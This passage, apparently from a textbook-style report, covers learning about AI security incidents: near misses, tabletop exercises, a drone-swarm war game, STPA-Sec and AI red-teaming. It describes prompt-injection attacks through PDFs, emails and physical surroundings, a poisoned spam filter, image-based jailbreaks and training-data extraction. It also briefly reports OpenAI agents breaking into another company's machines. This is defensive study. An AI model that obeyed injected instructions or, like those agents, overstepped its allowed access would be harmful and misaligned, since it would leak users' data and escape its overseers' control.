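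To study a near miss, the analyst imagines changing the fact that prevented the harm. For example, the analyst could ask whose files the agent would have deleted, and how quickly Amazon would have noticed, if the person who tampered with Amazon Q had made no syntax error. In a hypothetical history, the analyst changes more than one fact, for instance by supposing that similar instructions reach the email assistant during a holiday, when nobody is reading the logs. Imagining incidents this way may expose a gap in the firm's plans, but it gives no information about how often such incidents happen.

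March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival. They distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. An organisation needs enough agreement to act, but a persuasive account can produce agreement even if it is wrong.

The choice of event can also mislead people. *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer* attributes the importance of some events partly to their "metaphorical power". An attack involving hundreds of AI agents is memorable, but a firm that prepares for another one may neglect the stolen logins behind several less dramatic incidents in ATLAS.

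### Near misses and the example of aviation

Near misses appeal to analysts because they usually outnumber accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation observes that an industry that learns only from rare events will rarely learn. But people often draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley had participants rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure, and participants tended to judge the near miss as a success. Someone at Amazon could similarly have taken the lack of damage as a sign that the company's release checks worked, although a syntax error prevented the harm.

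People can also give a near miss too much weight. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, points out that warnings and false alarms are hard to tell apart, even after an accident. After several near misses, some people feel that an accident is "overdue" and others expect their luck to continue, but neither feeling is a good basis for an estimate.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting such cases. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has gathered voluntary reports from pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers for almost 50 years. The reports are confidential, and NASA collects them rather than the FAA.

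However, collecting reports does not ensure that anyone learns from them. According to Georgetown University, a study by Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but were likely to overlook other kinds. The researchers give the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in 2000. They think a risky practice had come to seem normal because nothing bad had followed from it.

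Even a familiar kind of near miss may not lead to action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* uses data from US crash investigators to describe years of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there from 2011 to 2024. A fair test of whether such a pattern predicts a collision would also count the places with similar records and no collision, because the pattern looks obvious now that the collision has happened.

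Voluntary reports can't supply a rate either, because nobody knows how many close calls go unreported. NASA also tried surveying airline pilots. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), judged the survey's design appropriate but found problems with the sampling. It also noted that nobody had yet fully analysed the results or checked them against other sources. Analysis also costs money, and Adam Shostack suggests on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the reporting system could do more with a larger budget.

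### What AI security can copy

Ortega justifies borrowing from aviation by arguing that the worst accidents with frontier AI, like the worst events in aviation and nuclear power, could kill thousands of people. This supports having a good reporting system, but it does not show that reports about AI would be as informative as reports about aircraft.

Confidentiality should carry over fairly easily from aviation to AI, and MITRE's incident-sharing site already offers it. Bieringer and colleagues note that attacks on AI generally don't depend on one particular model, so a warning from one firm could help many others with similar weaknesses, much as a warning about a common aircraft part helps several airlines. They want an independent third party to oversee reporting and advise the organisations affected. Ortega proposes a government agency with more power, much like the FAA, which can make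 new rules after an accident.

Adversaries pose a harder problem for an AI reporting system. Unlike a report about ice on an aircraft wing, a published report about a prompt injection can help others repeat the incident. The system would therefore have to withhold some details, at least until other firms had protected themselves, which would make its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

The people involved may also not know that anything happened. A pilot who narrowly misses another aircraft will often realise it, but the email firm might find nothing unusual in its logs. The cause is also hard to establish. Ortega acknowledges that investigators cannot reliably explain a particular output with current tools, so they would have to run tests on the model. The developer may have replaced it by the time they finish.

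A form designed for accidents would also omit information that defenders need. Bieringer and colleagues examined the OECD's common format for AI incidents. Its 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed and how, but none covers the attacker's identity or capabilities.

Firms would also need a rule for deciding which near misses to report. A filter might block hundreds of malicious emails a day, and a report on each would be useless. Firms could base the rule on Ortega's definition of an incident as an event that weakens a claim in a developer's safety argument. If the filter blocks an email as expected, the firm has nothing to report. But if a malicious email gets through and causes no harm only because the mail server was down, the firm's claim about its filter was wrong, and it should record the event and correct its threat model.

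## How tabletop exercises and war games are built and run

A firm that has recorded no incidents or near misses can still invent an incident and see how its staff would cope. The email firm might discover in an afternoon that nobody on duty at weekends has permission to switch off the assistant. How much an exercise reveals depends largely on what the organisers decide beforehand and what they leave to the players.

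### Scenarios, tabletop exercises, war games and simulations

A scenario is a written account of an imagined event. A manager can read one and think about it, but organisers also build exercises from scenarios.

| | Who decides what happens | Does the opponent adapt? | What fixes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The author | No | The text |
| Tabletop exercise | The organisers write the events, and participants say how they would respond | Usually not | Mostly the script |
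| War game | Opposing players | Yes | The players' moves, plus an umpire or rules |
| Computer simulation | The programmer, in advance | Only in ways the program allows | The rules, the starting numbers and chance |

Suppose the email firm wants to prepare for the rival's PDF. In a written scenario, the PDF would work and a customer's records would leave the firm on Friday. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator would tell staff that a customer has received somebody else's figures and ask what they would do. If they say they would switch off the assistant, the facilitator may note this and read out the next inject anyway. In a war game, somebody plays the rival. If the staff block PDFs, that player can put the instructions in the body of the email instead.

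A computer simulation is better than a war game at estimating probabilities. Suppose each malicious email has a 2% chance of making the assistant leak a record and, independently, a 1% chance of being noticed by an employee. The rival keeps sending emails until one of these things happens. If an email that does both counts as a theft, the chance of a theft is 0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or about 67%. Doubling the chance that an employee notices each email lowers this to about 51%. A single war game has only one outcome, so it could not produce either figure. But the simulated rival can move its instructions out of the PDF only if the programmer thought of that tactic beforehand.

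All four differ from a red-team exercise, in which people attack a real system and its actual behaviour fixes the outcome.

### Designing an exercise

Organisers should start with a question whose answer could change what the organisation does. "Raising awareness of AI risks" is a poor purpose for an exercise because almost any discussion would achieve it. The email firm could ask whether it can block the assistant's outgoing mail within an hour of the first suspicion, at any time of the week. If the exercise shows that it can't, the firm will know what to fix.

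The scenario has to be believable enough that players don't spend the session disputing it. Zenity's demonstration would suit the email firm because it worked on a copy of a similar system. The organisers need a full account of what has happened in the scenario, including the parts the players will never see. Otherwise they will have to improvise when a player asks to see the server logs, and may contradict themselves later.

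People usually play themselves in a tabletop exercise, so the firm should invite those who would have to act in a real incident. That includes whoever answers customers' complaints, and preferably someone from the company that provides the model. If the firm's own developer plays the provider, they will probably make it seem quicker and more helpful than it would be. Players should also have only the information they would have in their jobs.

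The injects then release the story piece by piece. The email firm's might look like this:

| Time in the scenario | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:40 | A customer complains that a report contains another company's figures | Who decides whether this is a fault or a security incident? |
| Friday, 17:15 | The logs show the assistant opening a record that it had permission to open | Does the assistant keep running over the weekend? |
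| Friday, 18:00 | The provider replies that the model is working normally | What evidence would persuade the provider to look again? |
| Saturday, 09:00 | A second customer complains, and a journalist calls | Whom does the firm tell, and how much? |

An inject should leave the players with a real choice. If the 17:15 message were "the logs show a prompt injection", it would give away the diagnosis, and the organisers would not learn whether the staff could have reached it themselves.

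Adjudication means deciding what the players' moves achieve. A scripted tabletop exercise needs little of it, but a war game can't continue without it. An umpire may use judgement, which is quick and can handle unexpected moves, but the players are then learning what the umpire believes, which may be wrong. Fixed rules are more consistent. For example, if the rival sends 100 emails with a 2% chance of success each, the umpire could draw a number from 1 to 100 and count anything up to 87 as a theft. But the 2% is itself a guess, which is a bigger problem for AI systems than for most others because people often can't predict how a model will respond to a particular text. Sometimes the umpire has to say that nobody knows and that the firm should test it.

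Somebody other than the facilitator should record each decision, who made it, when, and on what information. Without the times, the email firm could not answer its own question about the first hour. Memory is a poor substitute, because participants may all be sure later that they wanted to switch off the assistant straight away.

The last step, follow-up, is easy to neglect. Each change needs a person responsible for it and a deadline, and the firm should run the exercise again once the changes are in place.

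### The American exercises of 2024

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, and AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI.

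CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was designed to show how information would move between companies and the government. The JCDC is CISA's partnership with private companies. The objectives include exploring what participants could share about an attack on an AI system, examining how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

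CISA has published the exercise script. Its main elements are a poisoned spam filter, a counterfeit model that someone downloads, government players who arrive without knowing the history, and injects about attacks that never became public. The agency's objectives suggest the purpose of each element.

An attack on a spam filter's model can be hard to recognise. When someone poisons the filter's training data, people see unwanted messages in their inboxes, as they do on ordinary days. The players have to decide when missed spam is reason to suspect the training data, and who can check it. If the company bought its filter, the vendor probably holds the data. The usual remedies may also fail. Restoring last month's backup is sensible after most break-ins, but last month's filter may already have learned from the poisoned examples.

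The counterfeit model is difficult to handle because information about it is split between organisations. The company that downloaded it knows which of its machines ran it, the website that hosted it can see who else downloaded it, and the developer whose name the counterfeiter used may know nothing. An inject like this lets the organisers see whether players think to warn the others or only clean up their own machines.

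Bringing government players into an exercise late, without telling them what has happened so far, tests whether the companies can explain an incident to someone who has just heard of it. Real officials will often be in this position, because a company may investigate for days before calling them. Players who had seen every earlier inject would fill the gaps from memory, and nobody would notice which facts the companies had failed to pass on.

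In the injects about unpublished attacks, players encounter the secrecy that keeps so many incidents out of the public record. A player who learns that another organisation withheld useful information can ask whether their own lawyers would have let them share it. The answers probably make companies look more open than they are, because players risk nothing by telling CISA and fifty colleagues that they would share information, whereas a company that admits to a real theft could lose its customers.

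Four hours is also short for such a large group. In a single discussion, 50 people would have less than five minutes each, even with no time set aside for the facilitators. That is enough time to find out that companies disagree about when to call the government, but probably not to resolve the disagreement.

CISA held a second exercise in September 2024 with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. Bringing in the operators was a useful change because their priorities differ from those of companies that sell models. A power grid operator or a hospital, for example, may not be able to switch off a suspicious system while the vendor investigates.

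The participants tested a draft of the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, CISA's guidance on how companies and government should work together during such an incident. In June, Washington Technology reported that CISA planned to release the playbook at the end of 2024 and then test it in the second exercise. Instead, CISA used the exercise to test the draft and published the playbook in January 2025. A draft is easier to change than a published playbook, but the exercise could not show whether people who had not helped to write the finished version would be able to follow it under pressure.

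The playbook is still a more concrete result than many exercises produce. CISA has also released the scenarios, so other organisations can run them with their own staff. Neither shows that companies now share more information. The playbook is only guidance, so a company with an embarrassing incident can ignore it.

### From unacceptable losses to unsafe commands

CISA's organisers chose their events with information sharing in mind. An organisation that wants to examine its own system can use STPA-Sec to find events worth playing out. STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to prevent accidents. Analysts begin with the losses they can't accept and work back to the commands that could cause them.

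For the email assistant, the method would go roughly as follows.

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss would be that customers' confidential data reach outsiders. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to the loss, such as a report that contains another customer's records.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. The assistant gives commands to the database and the mail server. Hardly anything comes back to the staff, because nobody checks the reports.
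3. Identify the unsafe control actions, the commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances. Analysts consider commands that come at the wrong time or for too long, commands that do harm, and necessary commands that never come. The assistant might send a report while it contains somebody else's data, or ask the database for a record that the task does not require.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about. The rival's PDF is one way, but a muddled email from an honest customer could have the same effect.

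*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) argues that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether anyone intended harm. Fixing one flaw can therefore prevent both. For example, restricting the assistant to the sender's own record would stop both the PDF and the muddled email.

STPA-Sec also looks promising for finding excessive agency, which all three methods missed in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison. In STPA-Sec, analysts list the commands the assistant can send to other parts of the system and ask when each would be harmful. An analyst who lists "requests any customer's record" may well ask why the assistant can do that. They did not test STPA-Sec in the comparison, though, so this remains a reasonable guess.

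The method does not estimate how likely an attack is. It also depends on the diagram, so analysts who forget that the assistant can send mail will never ask when sending mail would be unsafe.

### A war game about a drone swarm

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked how well defenders could anticipate attacks with STPA-Sec if the attackers used the same approach. They cite earlier research at their institute that found red teams testing generative AI concentrate on the model instead of the whole system, and often don't connect their attacks to real harm. For example, a team may count the harmful answers it can get from a model without asking what anyone could do with them.

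In the hypothetical scenario, a military base uses a swarm of drones to watch its perimeter. One operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent. The operator tells the agent what to do, and the agent gives the drones their missions. A computer vision model identifies what appears in the camera footage, and the flight control system steers the drones.

The Blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences. The Red team did not know how Blue had built the system. It began by working out five responsibilities that any such system would have: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising things to report. Blue's design included all five. Red then tried to identify commands that would be unsafe in any system with those responsibilities, and what it would need to find out before attacking.

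The teams listed the same four losses: injury or death, damaged equipment, failure of the mission and leaked information. Blue ranked injury and death first and leaked information last, while Red ranked leaked information first. They also agreed on most hazards, but Blue missed the possibility that a drone would become uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues give three examples of attacks on the alerting system. In each, Red wants a drone to issue no alert when an unidentified person is present.

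| Red's attack | Blue's defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as the base's own troops | Printed markers that identify friendly troops to the cameras | Attack fails |
| Put patterns on intruders that make the vision model overlook them | Blue considered training the model on such patterns and filtering its input | Needs a practical test |
| Create ambiguous signals elsewhere, which the drone automatically goes to investigate | None | Attack succeeds |

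In the third attack, the drone investigates something suspicious, as its designers intended, and leaves the real intruder unobserved. The attack works without fooling any model. A test of the vision model alone would not have found this weakness, because it lies in how the system responds to an uncertain answer.

In the second, the researchers reached a question that players could not settle by argument. Whether a pattern hides a person from a camera depends on the model, the light and the distance, so an umpire who picked a winner would have been guessing. Walsh and colleagues leave the question open and treat that as a result, because defenders can learn from it which of their measures need testing on real equipment.

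Red came up with 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks (52%), and 10 of the 21 (48%) succeeded at least partly. Some targeted the AI components, such as planting a prompt injection in the physical surroundings or filling a language model's memory with false alarms. Others, such as jamming the radio or running down the battery, would work on almost any drone.

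An opposing team also provides the separate list of attacks needed to measure recall. Blue found a little under half of the attacks on Red's list. Its recall of all possible attacks could well be lower, because both teams used versions of the same method and probably missed some of the same attacks. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many attacks Blue listed that Red missed, so readers can't estimate the total number of attacks from the overlap between the two lists.

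They conclude that STPA-Sec "enables blue teams to anticipate red team attacks". The result only partly supports this, because Blue failed to anticipate most of Red's attacks. There was also no comparison team using STRIDE or no method at all, so nobody can say whether STPA-Sec helped. The war game seems to have stopped after one comparison of the two teams' plans. With another round, Blue could have told its drones to ignore some ambiguous signals, and Red could have looked for a way to exploit that.

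### A recipe for a threat scenario

Frontier developers build scenarios to find out how criminals or states might misuse their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends starting with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers can identify these outcomes by studying past disasters like NotPetya, the destructive 2017 malware, by surveying experts, or by holding a workshop with AI researchers and security specialists.

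They should then write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques used, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. Security specialists call the sequence of stages a kill chain, because blocking any stage stops the attack.

A recent case shows how far these five parts go. In autumn 2026 somebody attacked financial organisations in South Korea. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports breaches at two banks and the theft of data on tens of thousands of customers. TecnoAndroid's *G7, esercitazioni anti cyberattacchi per le banche nell’era IA* adds details from the security company CrowdStrike, which investigated the campaign. A bank elsewhere could turn the case into an exercise:

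| Part of the scenario | The South Korean campaign | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person, allegedly from China | How long this person would persist against a better defence |
| Weaknesses | A matter for the investigators | A weakness that the bank might really have |
| Techniques | ARTEX, a tool that automates attack testing, together with AI models and traditional methods | The traces that each would leave in the bank's logs |
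| Stages | Breaking in, copying data, looking for buyers | The time between stages |
| Impact | Stolen data on tens of thousands of customers | The cost, and which services would stop |

The last column turns a threat scenario into an exercise. The recipe describes the whole attack as its author sees it, but the bank's staff would see it in fragments and out of order. For example, they might hear about the stolen data from a buyer before they found the break-in.

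The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers also use the scenarios to look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers most need help, so that they can concentrate their safeguards there. In the South Korean case, according to Curi, the attacker asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. If finding buyers was the hard part, refusing that request would have hindered the attacker more than refusing to explain a well-known hacking technique. The Forum recommends tabletop exercises for this analysis, with incidents that combine AI misuse and conventional attacks.

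STPA-Sec and the Forum's recipe both start from a bad outcome, but the recipe then requires an attacker. That requirement would have been hard to meet for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into another company. An analyst using STPA-Sec could have written "the agent sends commands to a machine outside the test" as an unsafe control action without deciding who, if anyone, wanted it to happen. The recipe is more useful when the attacker's skill matters, because STPA-Sec treats an amateur and an intelligence service alike.

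Scenarios can also leave out important attackers. The Forum observes that developers' safety frameworks mostly address whether a model would help people with little skill, and generally set no thresholds for its use by highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups could do the most damage. A developer that bases its scenarios only on its own thresholds will rarely rehearse an attack by a state.

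### RAND's games about public unrest

RAND's *Infinite Potential* is about a national crisis. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND researchers ran seven two-hour games about how an adversary might exploit public anger over AI. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security.

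In the scenario, China runs a disinformation campaign in the United States that plays on fears about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players had to work out who was responsible and what the government should do. Notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard form, and the researchers looked for themes that recurred across the games.

RAND draws five main lessons:

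- Ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses may be too weak against a fast campaign of this kind.
- Public trust in AI is a matter of national security, because hostile messages worked on people who already distrusted the government and AI companies.
- Players struggled to establish who was responsible, and to decide on a response, in time for it to be useful.
- State and local officials may face such a campaign first, without good communication with federal agencies.
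- The United States and its allies lack the means to attribute and answer these attacks together.

The evidence for these lessons is uneven. The third is based on what observers saw the players do. With seven groups, the difficulty is also less likely to have come from one indecisive chairman, although a two-hour limit would make anyone's decisions look rushed. The lesson about trust has weaker support, because nobody in the room belonged to the distrustful public and the scenario assumed from the start that China could exploit people's grievances. The games could hardly have shown the players to be wrong about how such messages work, though the players may be right.

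Much the same applies to the lessons about states and allies. All the players had federal roles, so they could notice that they didn't know whom to call in a state government, but they couldn't learn how a governor would have responded.

These games, as RAND calls them, were closer to tabletop exercises because the players all belonged to one government and worked through a campaign that the researchers had written. If another team had played China, it could have changed its messages once the Americans began to answer them, and the games would have tested both whether officials could agree on a response and whether it worked.

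The researchers recommend, among other things, that the government write playbooks for AI incidents, get better information about frontier AI development and decide which agency leads when a campaign crosses state lines. One could test the last recommendation by rerunning the scenario with a lead agency in place and measuring whether the players decide sooner.

### Exercises by banks and AI developers since July 2026

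After the summer's incidents, financial authorities began planning their own exercises. On 15 October 2026, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Bangkok and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that the authorities will use the results to check their procedures and revise their manuals. Private banks may take part in some exercises. TecnoAndroid noted that the G7 had not given dates or named any private participants when it announced the plan.

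According to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Financial Times reporting, possible scenarios for the planned G7 simulation of attacks on banks include a cyberattack made more powerful by AI and an attack on the infrastructure behind AI. These would test different things. In the first, the banks' AI systems might work normally while an attacker uses a model to find holes in the banks' other software. In the second, several banks could lose the same AI service at once, and a bank that had planned to switch to a competing provider might find all the others trying to do the same.

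Organisers also have to make the timing of events realistic. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by LB.ua, attackers had used a new software flaw by the day it became public in more than 70% of cases in 2026, compared with about 20% in 2018. If one inject announces a flaw and the next, set a week later, reports a break-in, players get a week to install the patch, which most real victims no longer have. Announcing both at once would be more realistic.

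Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 stress test, which examines how financial firms would respond to serious cyber incidents and the disruption that follows. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents happened at once. A firm can do well in the first exercise and still suffer in the second, for example if regulators in two countries give it contradictory instructions.

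AI developers say much less about their exercises. Curi reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in order to be prepared, and said it does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

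According to Curi, this planning is mainly about politics. The executives expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws Congress would take up afterwards, so much of the work is educating members of Congress now. That is a legitimate use of a scenario, but its purpose differs from that of CISA's or the G7's. A company could finish such an exercise with a well-prepared case for Congress and still not know who would shut down its agents outside working hours.

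## How red-team exercises search for failures

In a tabletop exercise, the email firm's staff might say that their filter would catch a PDF with hidden instructions, and nobody in the room could prove them wrong. A red team would send the PDF and see what the assistant did, but it would learn only about the attacks it thought to try.

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). The term now covers two different activities. A cyber red team tests a whole organisation by imitating a chosen adversary, such as a criminal gang. It works under rules of engagement, an agreement about what the testers may attack and how. An AI red team often has the narrower job of sending inputs to one model and looking for outputs that its developer doesn't want.

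Suppose the email firm hired both a cyber red team and an AI red team. The cyber red team, playing the rival, might steal an employee's login and copy the customer file without touching the language model. The AI red team might find dozens of ways to make the rented model obey hidden instructions, but never check which records the assistant can open. The firm would need both reports to understand where it is vulnerable, and even then, neither team might have tested the two weaknesses together.

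### From objective to retest

An exercise starts with an objective that the testers can clearly meet or fail to meet. For the email firm, it could be to obtain another customer's record within two weeks using an ordinary customer account.

The threat model then sets the scope. Its adversary is the rival, so the testers get a customer account and a small budget, but no access to the firm's source code. The assistant, the customer database and the mail server are in scope because the rival's cheapest route runs through them. The model provider's servers are out of scope because the firm doesn't own them and can't authorise attacks on them.

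*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the host organisation and the testers owe each other. The host defines the scope, the adversary and the evidence it wants, gives the testers reasonable legal protection, and says when they may publish. The testers use their experience to help shape the rules, stay within them, and report what they find through the agreed channels. The email firm's rules might require the testers to use invented customer records planted in the database, and to stop and phone a named manager if the system reveals a real one.

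During the attack, testers need to record every input and output, along with the time and model version. A language model may follow instructions in a PDF once in fifty attempts, so a tester who recorded only the successful attempt could not say how often the attack works. The provider may also replace the model during the exercise, so testers need the time and version to tell which model produced each result.

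A finding should connect the weakness to a harm. "In 6 of 200 attempts, the assistant sent a planted record to an outside address" is more useful than "The model followed hidden instructions" because the firm can see what an attacker would gain and has a figure to compare with the result after the repair.

The firm could fix the flaw by restricting the assistant to the sender's own record. The testers should then repeat the original attempts and try new variations, because a fix that merely blocked the wording of the successful PDF would stop the original attempts but might miss a variation. They should also check that honest customers still get their reports.

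The firm should use the findings to update its threat model. If the testers extracted a record through a market document on a website, the firm would have to add that route and reconsider who could use it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it may mean the route is closed or the testers didn't try hard enough.

Testers who attack only what the threat model lists can confirm its entries but will seldom find threats it omits. The firm could therefore reserve the last few days for attacks the testers choose themselves, within the same rules.

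### Testing the model or the system

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should develop as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it, so a red team that examines only one of them does not imitate an attacker well.

A systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams found evidence that the two fields work separately. All the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none reported an attack on an AI component.

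The division is striking, but it describes publications rather than practice. A researcher with a new attack on a model has little reason to write about scanning a network, and companies don't publish most of their exercises. The figures don't measure how many working red teams already do both.

Sinha and colleagues share the concern behind the drone war game, that AI red teams lose sight of real harm. For example, a team that gets a model to produce forbidden instructions may not ask whether a web search would find the same ones. Researchers also compete to raise an attack's success rate by a few points, which may make no difference to a criminal. Similarly, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. They propose testing both the model and the larger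 system over its whole life.

Others think AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions, including separate centres for disclosing vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that borrowing from cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Their concern has some merit, because the usual process of finding a flaw, fixing it and retesting assumes that a fix exists. Many flaws in ordinary software can be fixed with a small change to the code, but researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier and have made little progress in preventing it.

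Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity engineers already work with flaws they can't remove. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers patch particular attacks and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues suggest that red teams report an unpatchable weakness in a model as a class, with a separate entry for each attack that exploits it. The email firm would then keep "the model may follow instructions in attachments" open in its records after blocking the first malicious PDF.

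Better disclosure might also have prevented one repeated failure. Researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT and told OpenAI. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI made changes only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same weakness.

The case for testing the whole system is convincing for a firm that uses AI, because the harm depends on permissions that no test of the model alone would reveal. A developer also has to test the model by itself, because the model may end up inside thousands of products the developer has never seen. But it would be a mistake to treat a good result from that test as evidence that an email assistant built on the model is safe.

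### What Microsoft found in 100 products

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. They draw eight lessons, paraphrased here with an example or reason for each.

| Lesson | Example or reason |
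|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people use it | The same model poses more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing |
| Simple attacks are often enough | One model usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when they arrived in an image |
| Red-teaming is different from benchmarking | Standard tests measure known harms, but the team also had to consider new ones, such as automated phone scams |
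| Automation can cover more risks | Microsoft's PyRIT software varies attacks, runs them and scores the results |
| Human judgement is crucial | The team needed specialists to assess some of the content that models produced |
| Harmful content is common but hard to measure | To test an image generator for gender bias, the team ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand |
| Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | An outdated video component exposed an AI application to a well-known kind of attack |
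| Securing AI systems is never finished | A repair can create new risks, so the team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair |

The team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In one example, which closely resembles the email firm's problem, a scammer sends hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises emails. When planning an operation, the team starts with the impact and works backwards, much as an analyst does with an attack tree.

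The team plays attackers, but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't looking for it. The team would therefore test the email assistant with muddled emails from honest customers as well as malicious emails.

The video application is the best example of why red teams should test whole systems. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach the application's internal resources through an outdated component. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Someone who only typed prompts into the model would have missed the flaw, and improving the model would not have removed it.

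On prompt injection, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output, and that it may reveal any private information in its input. This is another reason for the email firm to limit what the assistant can read and send.

These lessons come from a company's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail, but they don't say how many problems the team found across all its operations or how many of the fixes lasted. The product teams are responsible for fixing what the red team finds. The cases show that this kind of testing can uncover serious flaws, but not that it usually does.

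### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on security theater, which is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They accept, however, that companies may red-team effectively in private.

Researchers examined six exercises made public by early 2024, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises had little in common. In some, people recruited online or at an event spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In two others, pre-release testing lasted six or seven months. The objectives ranged from specific national security risks to anything "harmful".

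All six exercises found problems, but none led the developers to withhold the model. Only three published examples of the harmful behaviour. The developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

A developer that finds a fault, repairs it and then releases the model has used red-teaming well, so the release of every model doesn't by itself prove that the exercises were for show. The missing evidence about repairs is a more serious problem, because a company could announce that it had red-teamed a model whether or not it had fixed anything. Feffer and colleagues also note that a company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend against a release, while outside testers usually have no power to prevent one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call for red-team exercises on AI, had already listed responsibility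 for them as an open question.

They also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with what they call dissentive risks, such as offensive language, where people disagree about what counts as harmful. Another 19 dealt only with risks they consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data, and 14 covered both. By this count, most of the research would have been of limited use to the email firm, whose main worry is a leak.

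The same paper partly answers the charge, since in each of the six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in response to such scepticism, and their cases add examples of flaws that matter outside a laboratory. Neither paper answers the objection about unpublished repairs.

Researchers have made several attempts to standardise red-team exercises. Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version of the model is being tested, whether the testers' resources match the adversary's, and who must fix the problems found. They want every report to state at least what the exercise cost, whether it met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests it ran. Microsoft's way of describing attacks could make reports easier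 to compare, but in 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed standardisation as an open question and warned that a single framework can be too restrictive.

Sinha and colleagues recommend rules of engagement that would add duties for both sides. Three of these researchers also worked on the "security theater" paper, so their proposal is better read as a development of that paper's criticism than as an independent answer to it. All of these proposals are voluntary. When NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted clearer guidance.

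### How many attempts are enough

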